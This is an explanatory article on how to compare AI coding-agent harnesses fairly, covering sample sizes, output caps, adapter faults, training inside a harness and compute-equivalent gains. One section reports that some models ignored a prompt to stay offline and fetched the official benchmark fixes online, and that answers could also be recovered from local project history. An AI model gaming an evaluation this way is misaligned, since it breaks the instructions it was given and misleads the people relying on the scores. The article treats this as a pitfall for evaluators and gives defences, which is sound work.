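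Liu and Han also ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on two other kinds of work. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the intervals ruled out any difference above 2 points. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code ranked first in one run and last in the next.

### What 45 tasks and 445 tasks can detect

To compare two harnesses with one run each, Liu and Han use McNemar's test, which ignores tasks on which the runs agree. They assume the runs disagree on 14% of tasks, the rate in their first round of harness swaps, so the test would use about six of 45 tasks.

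If the harnesses are equally good, each of the six disagreements is as likely to favor one as the other. The probability that all six favor the same harness is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%, just under the 5% threshold for significance. A split at least as uneven as five to one would happen by chance 22% of the time, so five to one isn't significant. The evaluator therefore needs all six to favor the same harness, which is a lead of 13 points. With fewer than six disagreements, no result can be significant. If the harnesses disagree on 14% of tasks, there will be at least six disagreements only 62% of the time, so the test can't reach the usual standard of detecting a true lead 80% of the time, however large the lead is. It will detect a true lead of 13 points about half the time.

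With 445 tasks, the runs disagree on about 62. A 40 to 22 split, a lead of 18 tasks or 4 points, is then enough to distinguish a real effect from noise. A harness whose true advantage is exactly 4 points will reach that lead only about half the time. To reach it four times in five, a harness needs a true advantage of about 5.2 points.

These limits depend on the 14% figure. A harness that fails on almost everything will disagree with a good one on far more than 14% of tasks, so 45 tasks are plenty to show that it is worse. But a company that tries two decent harnesses on 45 of its old bugs will probably learn little about which is better at fixing them. It may learn more about their cost, which differed by a factor of three to four with one of Liu and Han's models.

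### Pairings in which the harness mattered

The clearest exception is Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger task set. One likely cause is the output cap, the limit on the length of a single response. OpenCode cut responses off at 32,000 tokens and didn't ask the model to continue. Of its 447 attempts, 34 ended this way and 33 of those failed, usually before the model had changed any file. Claude Code cut off responses in 52 attempts, but it asks the model to continue, and only one attempt ended at the cutoff.

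Liu and Han tested this explanation by raising OpenCode's cap to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). When they instead excluded every task on which an attempt had hit a limit or been lost to a technical fault, OpenCode's deficit shrank to between 3 and 5 points. The cap may therefore explain about half of the gap, though the excluded tasks may be unusual in other ways.

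They also tried giving OpenCode the prompt that Claude Code uses to make a model continue. They tested this on 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed, either because its last response was cut off or because it had changed no files. The modified version succeeded in 63% of attempts, compared with 59% for the unmodified version on the same tasks. Liu and Han had chosen these tasks because OpenCode failed them once, so some were bound to go better the second time. Without rerunning the unmodified version, they would have credited the new prompt with an improvement that was mostly due to chance.

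OpenCode had both the largest lead and the clearest deficit in the study. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, it was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent over two runs, with a 90% interval of 7 to 23. That lead is probably an overestimate because it was the largest of 21 such differences, and on the larger task set it was under 2 points. Still, OpenCode's standing varied more from model to model than chance would readily explain, so it is worth retesting a good harness after switching models.

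### Faults that look like harness effects

The largest effect of this kind came from connecting the same harness to a benchmark in two ways. Zheng and colleagues ran OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 through a bare adapter, in which the model had to write out its changes as a patch. A patch is a text file that lists the lines to remove and add, and one wrong line number can make it unusable. With their full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark's own program produced the patch. The success rate was 19.3% with the bare adapter and 71.2% with the full one. (Liu and Han quote 19.1% and 73.4%, apparently from an earlier version of the paper.)

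With the bare adapter, 69.1% of patches could not be applied to the code, compared with less than 1.5% with the full adapter. On the tasks where the patch could be applied, the bare adapter's success rate works out to about 62%, much closer to the full adapter's. Most of the 52-point gap between the adapters therefore reflects the format of the answer. The full 52-point gap is more than twice as large as any gap between harnesses in the same study.

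A faulty setup can also raise scores by leaking the answers. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so the official fixes are online. In Liu and Han's early runs with internet access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix in 312 of 439 attempts (71%), while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Attempts that fetched the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those that never used the network. A comparison under these conditions would have favored the models and harnesses that looked up the answer most often. Liu and Han had relied on the prompt to keep agents offline. They discarded the results and blocked the network.

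Blocking the network doesn't always prevent a model from looking up the answer. Zheng and colleagues found that the fixes for many non-Python tasks were still in the project's local version history. After they removed the later history, none of eight models scored higher than before, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points. Each model had only one run before and one after, so a drop as small as Qwen 3.6-flash's 2 points could be noise, but chance is a less likely explanation for the lack of any gain across all eight models.

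Fixing one problem in the setup can also cause another. OpenCode downloads its search program the first time it needs it, which fails offline, so Liu and Han had to install the program in advance. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, OpenCode scored 11 points lower on the hard tasks without the search program. The difference was only five tasks, but an evaluator who hadn't noticed the program was missing might have blamed OpenCode's design.

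In an extreme case, a benchmark score may not depend on the model at all. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The scaffold handled the retries, removed duplicates and submitted the result. The scorer checked the form of the answer but not its contents, so invented records earned the same score as correct ones. Kimi and Claude each scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

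Zhang and colleagues then left those decisions to the model and checked the answers against the true records. Eight models now scored between 0 and 0.974, where 1 is perfect. In a two-by-two test with seven of the models, these differences appeared only when both changes were made. Running a harness with no model takes little effort and could have exposed the problem at the start.

### Finishing a run and solving the task

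An agent can fail because its solution is wrong, or because it crashes, runs out of time or hands in nothing that the evaluator can score. *When Agents Fail* separates these with a valid completion rate, the share of runs that end normally with a scorable result, right or wrong. Its coding test selects tasks by the same rule as Liu and Han's hard set, which gives 45 tasks, and it has four runs of each pair. These are the percentages for two of its models:

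| | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.7, valid completion | 25.6 | 95.0 | 96.1 | 39.4 |
| Kimi K2.7, solved | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, valid completion | 99.4 | 99.4 | 94.4 | 99.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, solved | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |

DeepSeek finishes properly in every harness, and its success rate varies by only 5 points. Kimi's success rate varies by 38 points and is lowest in the two harnesses where most of its runs don't finish properly. But these runs don't explain the whole gap. Even among the runs that do finish properly, Kimi solves at most 27% in Codex CLI, compared with about half in OpenCode.

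A high completion rate doesn't guarantee good work either. On ClawMark, a set of office tasks that last several simulated days, Kimi finished validly in 100% of its runs in Codex CLI but scored 12 out of 100. The evaluator gives credit for work completed before a run breaks off, so Kimi could score 59 in DeepAgents even though only 53% of its runs there finished validly. Kimi stated an intention to act but then took no action in 7% of attempts in Codex CLI and 40% in Pi CLI, where it also scored 12. Those attempts scored almost the same as the others in the same harness, so the cause of the low scores remains unclear. Two other models scored around 60 in Codex CLI, which suggests a problem with Kimi's use of that harness rather than with the harness in general.

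Whether an unfinished run should count as a failure depends on what stopped it. Liu and Han count a run as a failure if it hits a limit on time, steps or output, because a user of that harness would hit the limit too. They leave out runs lost to a technical fault in the test system. Someone asking what a model is capable of would also want its results on the runs that finished. The evaluator should choose a rule in advance, because leaving out the runs that hit a limit roughly halves OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B.

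### Adding what is missing and choosing among mature harnesses

In the SWE-bench grid of *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, the harness accounts for most of the variation, while in Liu and Han's results it barely matters on average. The two studies tested different things. The first added missing functions to a deliberately minimal harness, while Liu and Han compared three finished products that can all do the tasks.

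Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because mini-SWE-agent is also very small. Unlike Claude Code and OpenCode, it doesn't automatically shorten the history, and with Qwen3.8-27B on the hard tasks, 11 of 45 attempts in one run overflowed the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). But the other harnesses had solved only three of those 11 tasks, so the missing function lowered the score by at most about 7 points, and by at most 1.3 points on the larger task set. The effect could be larger with a smaller context window. Liu and Han cite a study in which managing the context nearly doubled a small model's score when the window held only 20,000 tokens.

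Removing a function may also do little harm if the agent can get the same result another way. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, so the model had to edit files through the command line. In a separate test, they removed the command line. Claude Opus 5 solved 34 to 37 of the hard tasks in these versions and 35 or 36 in the normal one.

A harness can also be mature for one model but not for another. Codex CLI is a finished product, but most of Kimi's coding runs in it produced no valid result. Differences between harnesses are hard to detect when a strong model is tested on easy tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 391 tasks in all three harnesses. It solved 358 of them in every harness and 15 in none, so only 18 tasks could show a difference between the harnesses.

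The programmer with the tax bug could see a large difference if she moved from the chat window to a harness that can run her tests. Once she has a harness that works reliably with her model, switching to another respected harness will probably change her success rate by only a few percentage points, and she may need hundreds of tasks to tell whether the switch helped or hurt. Most of the evidence comes from software repair, so this is less certain for other work.

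### A checklist for comparing harnesses

1. Decide what size of difference would change the decision, and work out how many tasks and runs it takes to detect it.
2. Fix all versions, and give the harnesses the same limits on time, steps and output. List any limits that still differ.
3. Test the scorer with a correct answer, an empty one and an invented one. Run the harness with no model, or with a simple script in its place.
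4. Block the network except for the connection to the model, and delete any later project history. Then check that every tool still works.
5. Try each harness on a few tasks and read the logs, looking for patches that can't be applied, cut-off responses and runs that stop early.
6. Write down which unfinished runs will count as failures.
7. Run each harness at least twice, alternating between them.
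8. Compare the results task by task. Report the difference with its interval, next to the flip rates for reruns and for the change of harness.
9. Report the valid completion rate beside the success rate.
10. After changing a harness to fix certain failures, rerun the unchanged version on the same tasks.
11. Treat the largest of many differences as a lead to follow up, and repeat it on new tasks before relying on it.
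12. Name the models, tasks and versions that the result covers, and test again when the model changes.

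## Testing whether stronger models need less help

If the effects of capability and use multiply, a harness that adds 10 points with today's model should add more with next year's. Boris Cherny predicted that the next model will instead eliminate the gain. He would be right if stronger models plan and recover from errors on their own, because the harness would then duplicate work they already do. Economists would call the model and harness complements in the first case, because having one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes in the second, because the model can do the harness's job.

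### Why a harness can be both

A harness complements a model when it supplies something the model can't produce, such as access to a shop's files or a way to run tests. A strong model can use a failing test to find the bug, which a weak model may be unable to do. A harness substitutes for capability when it supplies a step that a better model would take unprompted, such as planning or retrying a failed command.

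Many harnesses do both. Suppose a task requires a sound plan and then correct execution. Let p be the chance that the model makes a sound plan on its own, e the chance that it carries out a sound plan correctly, and r the share of bad plans that the harness repairs. The harness raises the success rate from ep to e(p + r(1 − p)), so it adds

er(1 − p)

A stronger model has a higher e, which raises the gain, and a higher p, which lowers it. With r = 0.5, three models might look like this:

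| Model | e | p | Score without the harness | Score with it | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 0.3 | 0.4 | 12% | 21% | 9 points |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 36% | 48% | 12 points |
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% | 85.5% | 4.5 points |

An evaluator who tested only the weak and middle models would conclude that stronger models gain more from help, but testing only the middle and strong models would lead to the opposite conclusion. In log-odds, the gain falls from 0.67 for the weak model to 0.50 for the middle one and 0.32 for the strong one, so the choice of scale matters here too.

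*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) makes a related distinction between a harness's ceiling, or how well good decisions would do in it, and its mismatch with a model, or how far the model's own decisions fall short. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, mini-SWE-agent had a larger mismatch than the Pi coding agent (0.34 against 0.21) but a much higher ceiling (0.63 against 0.38). It also scored higher, at 59.8% against 51.3%. A stronger model would presumably make fewer bad decisions, so it should gain most in harnesses where both numbers are high. The ceilings are estimates, because nobody knows the best possible decisions and the paper used a stronger model's choices instead.

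### Designing the test

To see whether the gain grows or shrinks, an evaluator needs a ladder of models, each run in every harness:

1. Use at least three models, preferably from one family, and rank them by their scores on other tasks.
2. Include a plain harness, and give all the harnesses the same tools and limits.
3. Choose tasks on which no model scores close to 0% or 100%.
4. For each model, measure the gain over the plain harness.
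5. Test whether that gain changes along the ladder, in points and in log-odds.

Many studies report the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst harnesses instead of its gain over a plain harness. That gap can be large because one harness helps the model or because another hurts it, and only the help is relevant to whether stronger models need less of it. Noise also makes the gap look bigger, because the gap can't be negative.

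### Five models on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran such a test after registering its predictions publicly. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, and gave every pair of model and harness three attempts at each. There were three harnesses:

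- ReAct is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- Planner-actor-rater splits the work into three roles. The planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out, and the rater accepts the answer or sends it back.
- Planner-then-executor has the model write a full plan without tools, then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

These are the percentages of correct answers at Level 2, leaving out attempts lost to a software fault:

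| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Best minus worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would have smaller gaps. This held at Level 1 within the Claude family, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But at Level 2, Opus had the largest gap. In a regression on both levels, the effect of the harness differed between models by far more than chance would explain, and most of the other models gained less than Opus from the two structured harnesses. Starace rejected the prediction because this difference was in the opposite direction.

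The gaps for Haiku and Opus have different causes, though. Opus did much better in both structured harnesses than in ReAct. Haiku gained 19 points from planner-actor-rater but lost 7 from planner-then-executor, so its gap is partly due to a harness that lowered its score. At Level 1, Haiku's gap arose mostly because planner-then-executor halved its score, from 46% to 23%.

Planner-actor-rater added 19 to 28 points for the Claude models at Level 2, but only 6 for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5, and neither of those two smaller gains was distinguishable from zero. Starace concludes that the model's family matters more than its strength, but strength could still be part of the explanation. Gemini and GPT-5.5 had the highest ReAct scores, and when the models are ordered by those scores, the gains rise and then fall, as in the planning example. The gains also rise and then fall in log-odds (0.8, 1.0,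 1.4, 0.3 and 0.1), so the ceiling at 100% isn't the cause. Two models from outside the Claude family are too few to separate the effects of family and strength.

### What the GAIA comparison leaves open

ReAct came with a web browser that the model had to operate page by page, while the structured harnesses had a search tool and a text editor, so any comparison with ReAct reflects differences in tools as well as structure. At Level 2, models that hit a tool error still reached the right answer in 38% of attempts with ReAct, 57% with planner-actor-rater and 51% with planner-then-executor. The structured harnesses' better recovery may come from the rater and the plan, or from tools whose errors are easier to recover from.

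Comparing the two structured harnesses, which did share their tools, gives a different result for the Claude family. Planner-actor-rater beat planner-then-executor by 26 points with Haiku, about 4 with Sonnet and 1 with Opus, and only Haiku's difference was distinguishable from zero. We would expect this pattern if stronger models need less structure. Opus's 28-point gap may then come more from the search tool than from planning or checking. But Gemini, also a strong model, scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor, so the choice of structure can still matter for strong models.

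The study lost 314 attempts to software faults, all with Claude models in the structured harnesses. If these count as failures, Opus's gap at Level 2 falls from 28 points to 14. Leaving them out could overstate the gap, because the faults may have occurred mostly during long attempts on hard questions. If every lost attempt had failed, planner-actor-rater would have added 14 points to Opus's ReAct score, 10 to Sonnet's and 11 to Haiku's. If every one had succeeded, it would have added 31, 26 and 27. Opus gains the most at both extremes, but the ranges overlap too much to settle the order.

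Starace had planned to leave reasoning on, but switched it off for all five models after trial runs showed unpredictable costs. A reasoning model does much of its planning and checking while it reasons, so switching reasoning off removed part of the ability that is supposed to make a harness unnecessary. The models may therefore need less help in ordinary use than they did in these tests.

The study also tested whether planning ahead helps most on questions that come with documents. Only one of the ten combinations of model and level supported this, and even that one did not once Starace left out the faulty attempts. Gemini and GPT-5.5 answered every Level 2 document question correctly with ReAct, so planning could not have raised their scores on those questions.

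### The narrowing on SWE-bench Verified

Public results on SWE-bench Verified seem to support the idea that stronger models need less help. Guo and colleagues collected scores for the same models in different harnesses. These are the ranges without the developers' own unpublished harnesses:

| Model | Harnesses | Lowest and highest score | Spread in points | Spread in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
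| GPT-4o | 3 | 23.2% to 38.8% | 15.6 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 33.6% to 53.6% | 20.0 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 52.8% to 63.2% | 10.4 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 64.9% to 72.4% | 7.5 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 3 | 73.2% to 77.6% | 4.4 | 0.24 |

The spread falls from 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 4 for the Opus models. The ceiling alone doesn't explain this drop. If the spread in log-odds had stayed at 0.83, a model with a worst score of 73.2% would have had a best score of about 86%.

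But the wide spreads at the top of the table depend on a single harness, the original SWE-agent. Without it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five remaining scores range from 49.0% to 53.6%. That spread of 4.6 points, or 0.18 in log-odds, is close to the spread for the Opus models. GPT-4o's two remaining scores are 38.4% and 38.8%. The spreads may therefore have narrowed because people stopped submitting results from a weak early harness. The lowest Claude 3.5 Sonnet score may also come from an older version of the model, since that entry is dated June 2024 and the other entries that specify a version list the October one.

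The last row also mixes two models, because the 73.2% is from Opus 4 and the other two scores are from Opus 4.5. Guo and colleagues warn that the submissions differ in reasoning settings and numbers of retries. The number of submissions per model also differs, and a larger set usually has a wider range of scores. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) counts ten entries on SWE-bench Verified that use Claude 4 Sonnet alone, but only two for Claude 4 Opus.

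Following the same two harnesses from model to model is a fairer test. SWE-agent with added tools beat mini-SWE-agent by 10.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.5 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 5.6 with Opus 4. The Opus 4 comparison uses a mini-SWE-agent score of 67.6% that Guo and colleagues mention. In log-odds, the lead falls from 0.43 to 0.35 to 0.27. This looks like substitution, but a decline of 5 points on 500 tasks could be chance, and the settings still weren't the same.

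Terminal-Bench 2.0 doesn't show the same narrowing. Among 20 models with results from at least three harnesses, Guo and colleagues found a median gap of 13.6 points between a model's best and worst harness. GPT-5 ranged from 33.9% to 49.6%, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged more widely, from 59.4% to 80.2%, even when measured in log-odds. These results come from public submissions, not a controlled test. *MemoHarness* (2026) applied an automatically discovered harness to six other models, and all of them improved, by between 4 and 23 points.

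*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) compares three open models in the same three harnesses, mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode, on 642 coding tasks, after repairing or removing tasks with faulty instructions or tests. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three models. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored at least 95% in every harness, so their scores had little room to vary. In log-odds the gaps are about 0.25, 0.57 and 0.72, which puts Kimi K3 much closer to Inkling. The weakest model still has the largest gap, but three models from three developers are limited evidence that stronger models depend less on the harness.

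### Developers' own harnesses

A developer can tune its harness to its own models, so we might expect Claude Code and Codex to beat general harnesses with those models. METR tested this in February 2026 by comparing time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR had already measured Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, which proposes several actions at each step and carries out the highest-rated one.

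METR then recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither was clearly better. Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5%, so it was probably no better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Some features of the test may have put the commercial harnesses at a disadvantage. Their developers designed them for work with a person who checks in, but METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. METR also used the ordinary GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might work better in Codex. In preliminary runs, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so two strong models may still need different amounts of structure.

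In *SWE-Serve*, Williams, Farris and colleagues (2026) found something similar on 53 tasks that involve changing software for running language models. With three runs per task, Opus 5 scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent and 69.8% in Claude Code, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent and 73.6% in Codex. The differences are nine and three of 159 attempts. The comparison slightly favors mini-SWE-agent, because Williams and colleagues picked these two models and their effort settings for their top scores in it, which were probably partly luck. In *TransHarness* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 73.2% on another coding benchmark in mini-SWE-agent and 70.8% in DeepSeek's own harness.

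*SWE Atlas* (2026) reports the opposite. On its coding tasks, which go beyond fixing reported bugs, OpenAI's models did notably better with Codex, and Anthropic's with Claude Code, than they did with mini-SWE-agent. They also made about 1.5 to 2 times as many tool calls, so some of the gain may come from doing more work rather than from a better fit between the model and the agent software.

These results suggest that a strong model can often do as well in a very simple harness as in its developer's product. They can't show that the need for help has fallen, because neither METR nor Williams and colleagues ran a weak model in the same harnesses.

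### Models trained inside a harness

Training can tie together the model and the harness, which so far have been separate parts that an evaluator can swap. For example, a developer can run an agent in one harness, save the records of its successful attempts, and fine-tune a model on them. The model learns that harness's tool names, output format and order of work as well as how to fix bugs.

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested what happens when such a model moves. Most open training records come from a harness called OpenHands. Thangarajah and colleagues took four open models that developers had fine-tuned for coding, along with the models they started from, and compared their scores on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses. These are the results for one pair in two of the harnesses:

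| | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | Loss on moving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before fine-tuning | 25.2% | 14.0% | 11.2 points |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, after fine-tuning in OpenHands | 49.7% | 20.4% | 29.3 points |
| Gain from fine-tuning | 24.5 points | 6.4 points | |

Fine-tuning added 24.5 points in OpenHands, but about 18 of them disappear in mini-SWE-agent. Some other switches caused even larger drops. SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B fell from 52.6% in OpenHands to 8.4% in OpenCode because OpenCode couldn't read the format of its tool calls, not because the model lacked skill.

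Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the sensitivity, because each base model's scores vary less across the four harnesses than those of the models built on it. But in the move from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent, SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B lost fewer points than its base model (15 versus 21). Training on varied formats didn't prevent the problem in another fine-tuned model, which fell from 50.5% to 15.6% on the same move.

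They favor planning as the explanation. Each harness has its own conventions about when to stop exploring, how to divide up the work and what to do after a failure, and a model trained in one harness may not fit another's conventions. Asking two of the models to write a plan first raised their scores in Claude Code and OpenCode by about 2 points, a small gain compared with the losses. Plans written by a stronger model helped more, but they can also contain knowledge about the bug, so the improvement doesn't prove that planning conventions were the problem.

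Other training experiments find a similar dependence. In *CoTrace* (2026), the fine-tuned model solved 10 more tasks than the original in the developers' own set-up. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 with a baseline harness, it solved an average of 18.3 of 89 tasks, and the original solved 18.7. Both the benchmark and the harness had changed, so the harness may not account for all of the lost gain. Training across several harnesses may help gains carry over. *Harness-S* (2026) reports that a model trained on related harnesses kept its lead over rival methods in Claude Code and OpenClaw, though its scores there were lower than in its home harness. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) couldn't establish whether its gains carried over to new harnesses.

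This undermines the division of credit between model and use. Training changed the weights but not OpenHands, so by the definitions used here the whole 24.5-point gain belongs to the model. The same training produces a gain of only 6.4 points when measured in mini-SWE-agent. Averaging the two gains wouldn't separate model from use, because the harness was part of the training.

The measured value of the harness has the same problem. Nebius's model scores 29 points lower when moved to mini-SWE-agent, which matters to someone who has already downloaded the model. A developer that planned to ship mini-SWE-agent could have trained the model in that harness instead, and might have lost far less. Measuring this would require training one copy of the model in each harness with the same budget, then testing both copies in both harnesses. Comparing the copies' scores in their own harnesses would show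 which harness is better to build on, and the drop in each copy's score after switching would show how much it depends on the harness it was trained in.

Outsiders can't run this test on commercial models, because they rarely know which harnesses a developer used in training. Of the twelve models in *SWE-Nexus* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 solved the most tasks in Claude Code and OpenCode, but GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 tied for first in Cline. Training, differences between the harnesses, or noise could explain this. If the programmer with the tax bug downloads an open model, she should find out which harness its developer trained it in and try that one first. A low score in another harness may be a poor measure of how well the model can fix her code.

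## Comparing gains at equal cost

Better use of a model often costs more. Step-by-step reasoning produces extra tokens, a harness that tests and repairs the model's output may call the model dozens of times, and ten attempts cost about ten times as much as one. In each case the user pays for more inference compute, and might have done better to spend the same money on a stronger model. If a comparison leaves out cost, readers may credit a harness with a gain that comes from spending more.

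### What the budget covers

Suppose the programmer with the tax bug can use a cheap model that costs $0.10 per attempt and fixes 20% of such bugs, or a strong one that costs $1 and fixes 60%. Her tests show right away whether a fix works, and she keeps trying until one does. If a model's chance of success is the same on every attempt, the average cost of a fix is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate. That is $0.50 with the cheap model and about $1.67 with the strong one.

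Now suppose she has no tests and must read every proposed fix, which takes $2 worth of her time. With the cheap model, an attempt then costs $2.10 and a working fix costs $10.50. With the strong model, an attempt costs $3 and a working fix costs $5. The strong model is now the better buy, although neither success rate has changed.

Comparing gains at equal cost requires a budget with a unit and a list of what it covers. Dollars suit a buyer, though vendors change their prices. Tokens are easy to count, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Anyone who trains a model or builds a harness also has to decide how many uses to spread the cost of that work over.

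### Compute-equivalent gain

In its 2023 survey, Epoch AI expressed the value of each method in training compute, which gave gains on different benchmarks a common unit. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match what a method adds. It takes four steps to find:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the method.
2. Measure the same model's score with the method.
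3. Find C′, the training compute at which a model of the same family reaches that higher score without the method.
4. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Suppose a model trained with 10²³ operations scores 40% with a plain prompt and 55% with a better one. If a larger model from the same family, trained with 5 × 10²³ operations, scores 55% with the plain prompt, the better prompt has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

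Epoch AI mostly calculated lower bounds, because a model whose score exactly matches the improved one's is rarely available. For instance, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model with a verifier, a second network that picks the best of 100 answers, beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one on math problems. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so adding the verifier was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold. In other cases, Epoch AI assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Training a verifier on each step of a solution, instead of only the final answer, added about 8 points on a math benchmark. A model with 200 times the compute had scored 20 points higher, so the 8 points were equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

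Here is one example from each of the survey's five classes of method:

| Class | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Toolformer, fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, math and dates | About the same |
| Prompting | Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tasks, lower elsewhere | 5 to 50 times |
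| Scaffolding | LATS, which searches a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on a coding test | About 80 times |
| Choosing among answers | A verifier that picks the best of 100 | Over 26 on math problems | About 200 times |
| Fine-tuning data | A small model trained on larger models' explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About the same |

Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's survey fall between 5 and 30 on the relevant benchmarks. But by the definitions used here, better fine-tuning data improves the model rather than its use, and part of Toolformer's gain also comes from training. The examples that leave the model's own weights unchanged are the ones that multiply the cost of running it.

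The compute-equivalent gain doesn't include that running cost. We can add it roughly by assuming that the cost of a token is proportional to the number of parameters, and then comparing the smaller model plus the method with the larger model that it matches or beats:

| Smaller model with the method | Larger model without it | Compute-equivalent gain | Smaller model's cost per question, relative to the larger |
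| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toolformer, 6.7 billion parameters | GPT-3, 175 billion | Over 20 | About 1/26 |
| PaLM 62B, reasoning in steps | PaLM 540B | About 9 | About the same |
| GPT-3 6B with a verifier | GPT-3 175B | Over 26 | About 7 times |
| AlphaCode 300M, 1 million samples | AlphaCode 9B, 1,000 samples | Over 100 | About 33 times |

AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, has the highest compute-equivalent gain in this table but also by far the highest relative cost per question, so the gain alone could make it look like better value than it is.

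Still, the verifier can be a good choice for a developer, who must train the model once before running it. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard approximations that training takes 6 operations per parameter for each training token, and running a model takes 2 per parameter for each token it produces. The GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens. Under these approximations, if an answer takes 200 tokens, the small model with its verifier uses less compute in total than the large model until it has answered roughly 700 million questions.

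### Where the conversion breaks down

These estimates are out of date because they rest on models up to GPT-4. Epoch AI also took the scores from other researchers' papers, which may favor the benchmarks on which a new method does best. The estimate for step-by-step prompting is probably too high, because PaLM 540B was trained on too little data for its size, which made it easier to match. Epoch AI found smaller gains when it used more recent models.

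The gain also depends heavily on the task. Toolformer's tools improved performance on factual questions more than a 20-fold increase in compute would have, but they made no significant difference to translation, even though one of the tools was a translator.

A very high gain may mean only that extra training hardly helps. If ten times the compute adds 1 point on some benchmark, a method that adds 3 points has a gain of 1,000. One of Epoch AI's straight-line estimates was 1.2 million, for a math model with better fine-tuning data and majority voting. Epoch AI considered some of these estimates implausibly high. For much agent work, the gain is undefined because there is no C′: a model without tools can't run a shop's tests, however long its developer trains it. An evaluator can still compare two harnesses.

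Gains from separate methods probably don't multiply, because different methods can correct the same mistakes. A calculator and a verifier, for example, both deal with arithmetic mistakes. If gains did multiply, tools with a gain of 20 on math and a verifier with a gain of 26 would together be equivalent to 520 times the training compute. Epoch AI suspected that combined gains fall well short of the product, but found few studies that had tested methods both separately and together.

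If a method had the same compute-equivalent gain for every model, using it would be like multiplying each model's training compute by the same factor. The gain from step-by-step prompting varies by model. On GSM8K, it helped PaLM 62B but not PaLM 8B.

### What repeated attempts buy

The simplest way to buy performance with inference compute is to run the model again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

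1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails. With p = 5%, 14 attempts give a 51% chance of at least one success, and 45 attempts give 90%.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 times on each task in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench tasks whose fixes change only one file. A single attempt solved 15.9% of the tasks on average, and the model solved 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

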